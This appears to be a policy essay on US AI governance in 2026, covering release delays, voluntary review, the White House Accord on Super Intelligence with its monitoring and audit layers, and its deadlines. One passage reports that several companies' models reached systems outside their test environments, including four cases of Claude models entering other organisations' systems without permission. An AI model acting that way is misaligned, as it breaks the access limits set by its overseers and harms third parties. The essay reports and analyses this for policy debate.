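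By the end of June the government was delaying releases. According to Kahn's *At the heart of Anthropic’s clashes with the U.S. government* (2026), OpenAI announced on 26 June that it was holding back the wide release of its new model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request and would release it in stages instead. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that a similar directive had already forced Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The Commerce Department had also applied export controls to Anthropic.

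Accelerationists complained about Trump's policy that summer mainly because of these delays. Sacks recalled on X that a year earlier Trump had called for a "pro-innovation" approach to winning the race with China. "We deviate from that strategy at our peril," he wrote. He criticized the departure from the strategy but called Trump himself "exactly right".

404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* is a journalist's criticism of the accelerationists for backing Trump, rather than another sign of this anger. It is also about other policies. Techmeme's *In backing Trump, effective accelerationists like Musk and Andreessen got a "Decel-in-Chief"* summarised it as an argument about tariffs and a brain drain.

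Sacks had predicted that voluntary review would lead to government control of releases, and within weeks of Trump's June order officials were controlling them. But the order's framework cannot have been the cause, because officials had until 1 August to design it. They used export controls and requests that a company would find hard to refuse, and they could have done the same without the order.

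Khan told Politico that the administration's approach amounted to "an almost complete moratorium on new releases" and was far more damaging than anything Biden had envisioned. He blamed officials who had dismissed the risks and so had done no preparatory work and hired no experts. He called the result "opaque, almost vibes-based". The Next Web (2026) noted that Biden's officials had planned to restrict exports of chips and model weights but had never tried to block releases in America.

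"Moratorium" is an exaggeration, since OpenAI was still releasing GPT-5.6 in stages, and CAISI's evaluations show that the government had prepared somewhat. But Khan's comparison with Biden is fair. The 2023 order gave officials no power to delay a model. Regular reports might have given them earlier warning of models like Mythos, because the ability to find and exploit software flaws was one of the subjects Biden had listed. This assumes that the models exceeded the compute threshold, which is uncertain for Anthropic's, and that someone competent read the reports. Anthropic told the government about Mythos anyway.

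Dean Ball, who wrote much of Trump's AI Action Plan while working in the White House, thought the administration's worries about the new models were "100 percent legitimate" but that it was probably going too far. He was about to join OpenAI, one of the companies affected. *The problem with US AI policy* (Nusca, 2026) quotes Microsoft's Brad Smith, who had already criticised Washington's incomplete rules, as saying, "Without rules, businesses can't plan." Critics of Biden's order had blamed it for the same kind of uncertainty.

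Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported in May that some critics of government safety evaluations worried they could be misused for political censorship. A published standard would make such misuse easier to detect than private requests do, so this concern supports clear rules as much as it supports having none.

Anthropic and other companies accepted the voluntary framework in August. Techdirt noted that officials had not disclosed the testing criteria or which models the framework would cover, and that they had reportedly excluded open models. Small start-ups and outside researchers therefore knew little about how it worked, and some people argued that the secrecy would favour large companies. Andreessen Horowitz had made much the same complaint about Biden's order, although Biden had published his thresholds.

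Leaving out open models also limits what the framework can achieve. Kimi K3, a Chinese model released that summer with open weights, was as capable as the leading American ones, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Under a voluntary agreement, American officials could have examined it early only if its developer had chosen to take part. Biden's reporting duties had much the same weakness.

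The leaders of some frontier developers were by now considering binding rules. On 14 July Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a "Frontier AI Standards Body", which the industry would fund and the federal government would oversee. It would test models before release. Participation would be voluntary at first, but the body's reviews might eventually become binding rules on access to the most powerful systems. Sacks had warned that voluntary review would become compulsory in this way, but Hassabis thought this was a sensible way to build up to regulation.

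### The accord of 29 September 2026

During the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had reached computer systems outside their test environments. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems without permission. These disclosures are another mixed result for Venkatasubramanian's experiment, because the companies admitted embarrassing failures but their internal controls had not prevented them.

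On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the term Trump now prefers for AI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signatories as Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX. According to *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026), Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House lunch where the executives agreed the accord, but their companies did not sign it.

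Zuckerberg, who had reportedly helped stop the draft order in May, was the accord's main author. Semafor and Politico reported that he had sent a draft to other executives before the lunch and that Huang had helped win support for it. The idea came from a conversation with the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was a start and something the whole industry could agree on.

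*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, watch for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure its models do not break into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an independent external auditor should then check them too. An independent committee of the company's board should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

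Independent auditors could find problems that a company's own staff had missed or preferred to ignore. The 2023 order did not require outside audits, so the accord is more demanding in this respect. But the auditors report to the company's board, and Mascellino mentions no duty to tell the government or the public what they find. Boards already have reason to worry about harm that could lead to lawsuits or lost customers, but the government wants the information so that it can protect people who have no connection with the company.

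Trump called the accord "morally binding", though it has no penalties, and praised the companies for "self-policing". The signatories accepted that it might eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", which NetChoice and Sacks could cite as proof that voluntary promises lead to regulation. Amodei sounded less satisfied than Trump, saying the technology had "very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion".

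Some outside experts were sceptical. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing" when models had already broken into other systems. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society wanted legal liability and regulation, arguing that competition drives developers to take unsafe decisions whose consequences fall on the public. This is the main weakness of voluntary promises, because developers are most tempted to break them when a rival is about to get ahead. But competition does not always override safety concerns. Rugaber and colleagues reported that OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over such concerns on 28 September, the day before the signing.

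Rugaber and colleagues also noted that the companies were already taking some of the accord's measures or had promised to. The accord may therefore change the signatories' behaviour less than the ceremony suggested.

### The deadlines and the three arrangements compared

The accord had no timetable until 3 December 2026, when the six companies met Trump's AI task force, which is chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Each company agreed to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a schedule for its technical controls by 31 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by that date, according to the White House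 statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

Four weeks is a short time to choose an auditor for such unusual work. The auditors may also start before they have much to audit against, since the companies don't have to set their minimum standards until a month later. Stan pointed out that the auditors have no deadline. So the board committees could hold their first meetings on time without an audit to discuss.

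The table compares the 2023 reporting duties with the two voluntary arrangements of 2026.

| | 2023 reporting duties | June 2026 order | September 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Every developer of models above the compute thresholds, and owners of very large clusters | Developers that volunteer, for models the NSA's director considers capable enough at hacking | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX |
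| What is shared, and with whom | Training plans, security measures and test results, with the Commerce Department | Access to the model itself, with federal agencies and then trusted partners | Reports from internal teams and external auditors, with the company's board |
| When | Regularly, whether or not a release is near; quarterly under the proposed rule | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Auditors hired by 31 December 2026; no date for their findings |
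| Does it bind? | Yes, until 20 January 2025, but officials could not block a release | No; the order rules out compulsory licensing | No; Trump called it "morally binding" |

The June order is the closest substitute for the 2023 reporting duties, and it may be better for hacking risks because officials can examine models themselves and choose them by capability rather than training compute. For biological and chemical weapons, the government depends on CAISI's separate agreements. The accord also covers those risks, but the findings stay inside the company.

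None of the voluntary arrangements requires a company to report its training plans or how it protects its weights. Officials can ask, and a cooperative developer may well tell them. But a well-funded American company could decide to train a very powerful model without signing any agreement. Under the 2023 order, it would have had to notify the Commerce Department once it planned a training run above the threshold. Now the government might not hear about the model until its release, unless officials found out some other way or a state law required disclosure.

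The deadlines of 3 December give the government slightly more influence over the companies that did sign. Those companies made promises without dates in September, and within about two months officials had secured dates and arranged to discuss progress with them. This is a mild version of the hardening that Sacks and Ropes & Gray predicted. So far it has affected only six companies, all of which agreed to it, and none of the deadlines had arrived as of early December.
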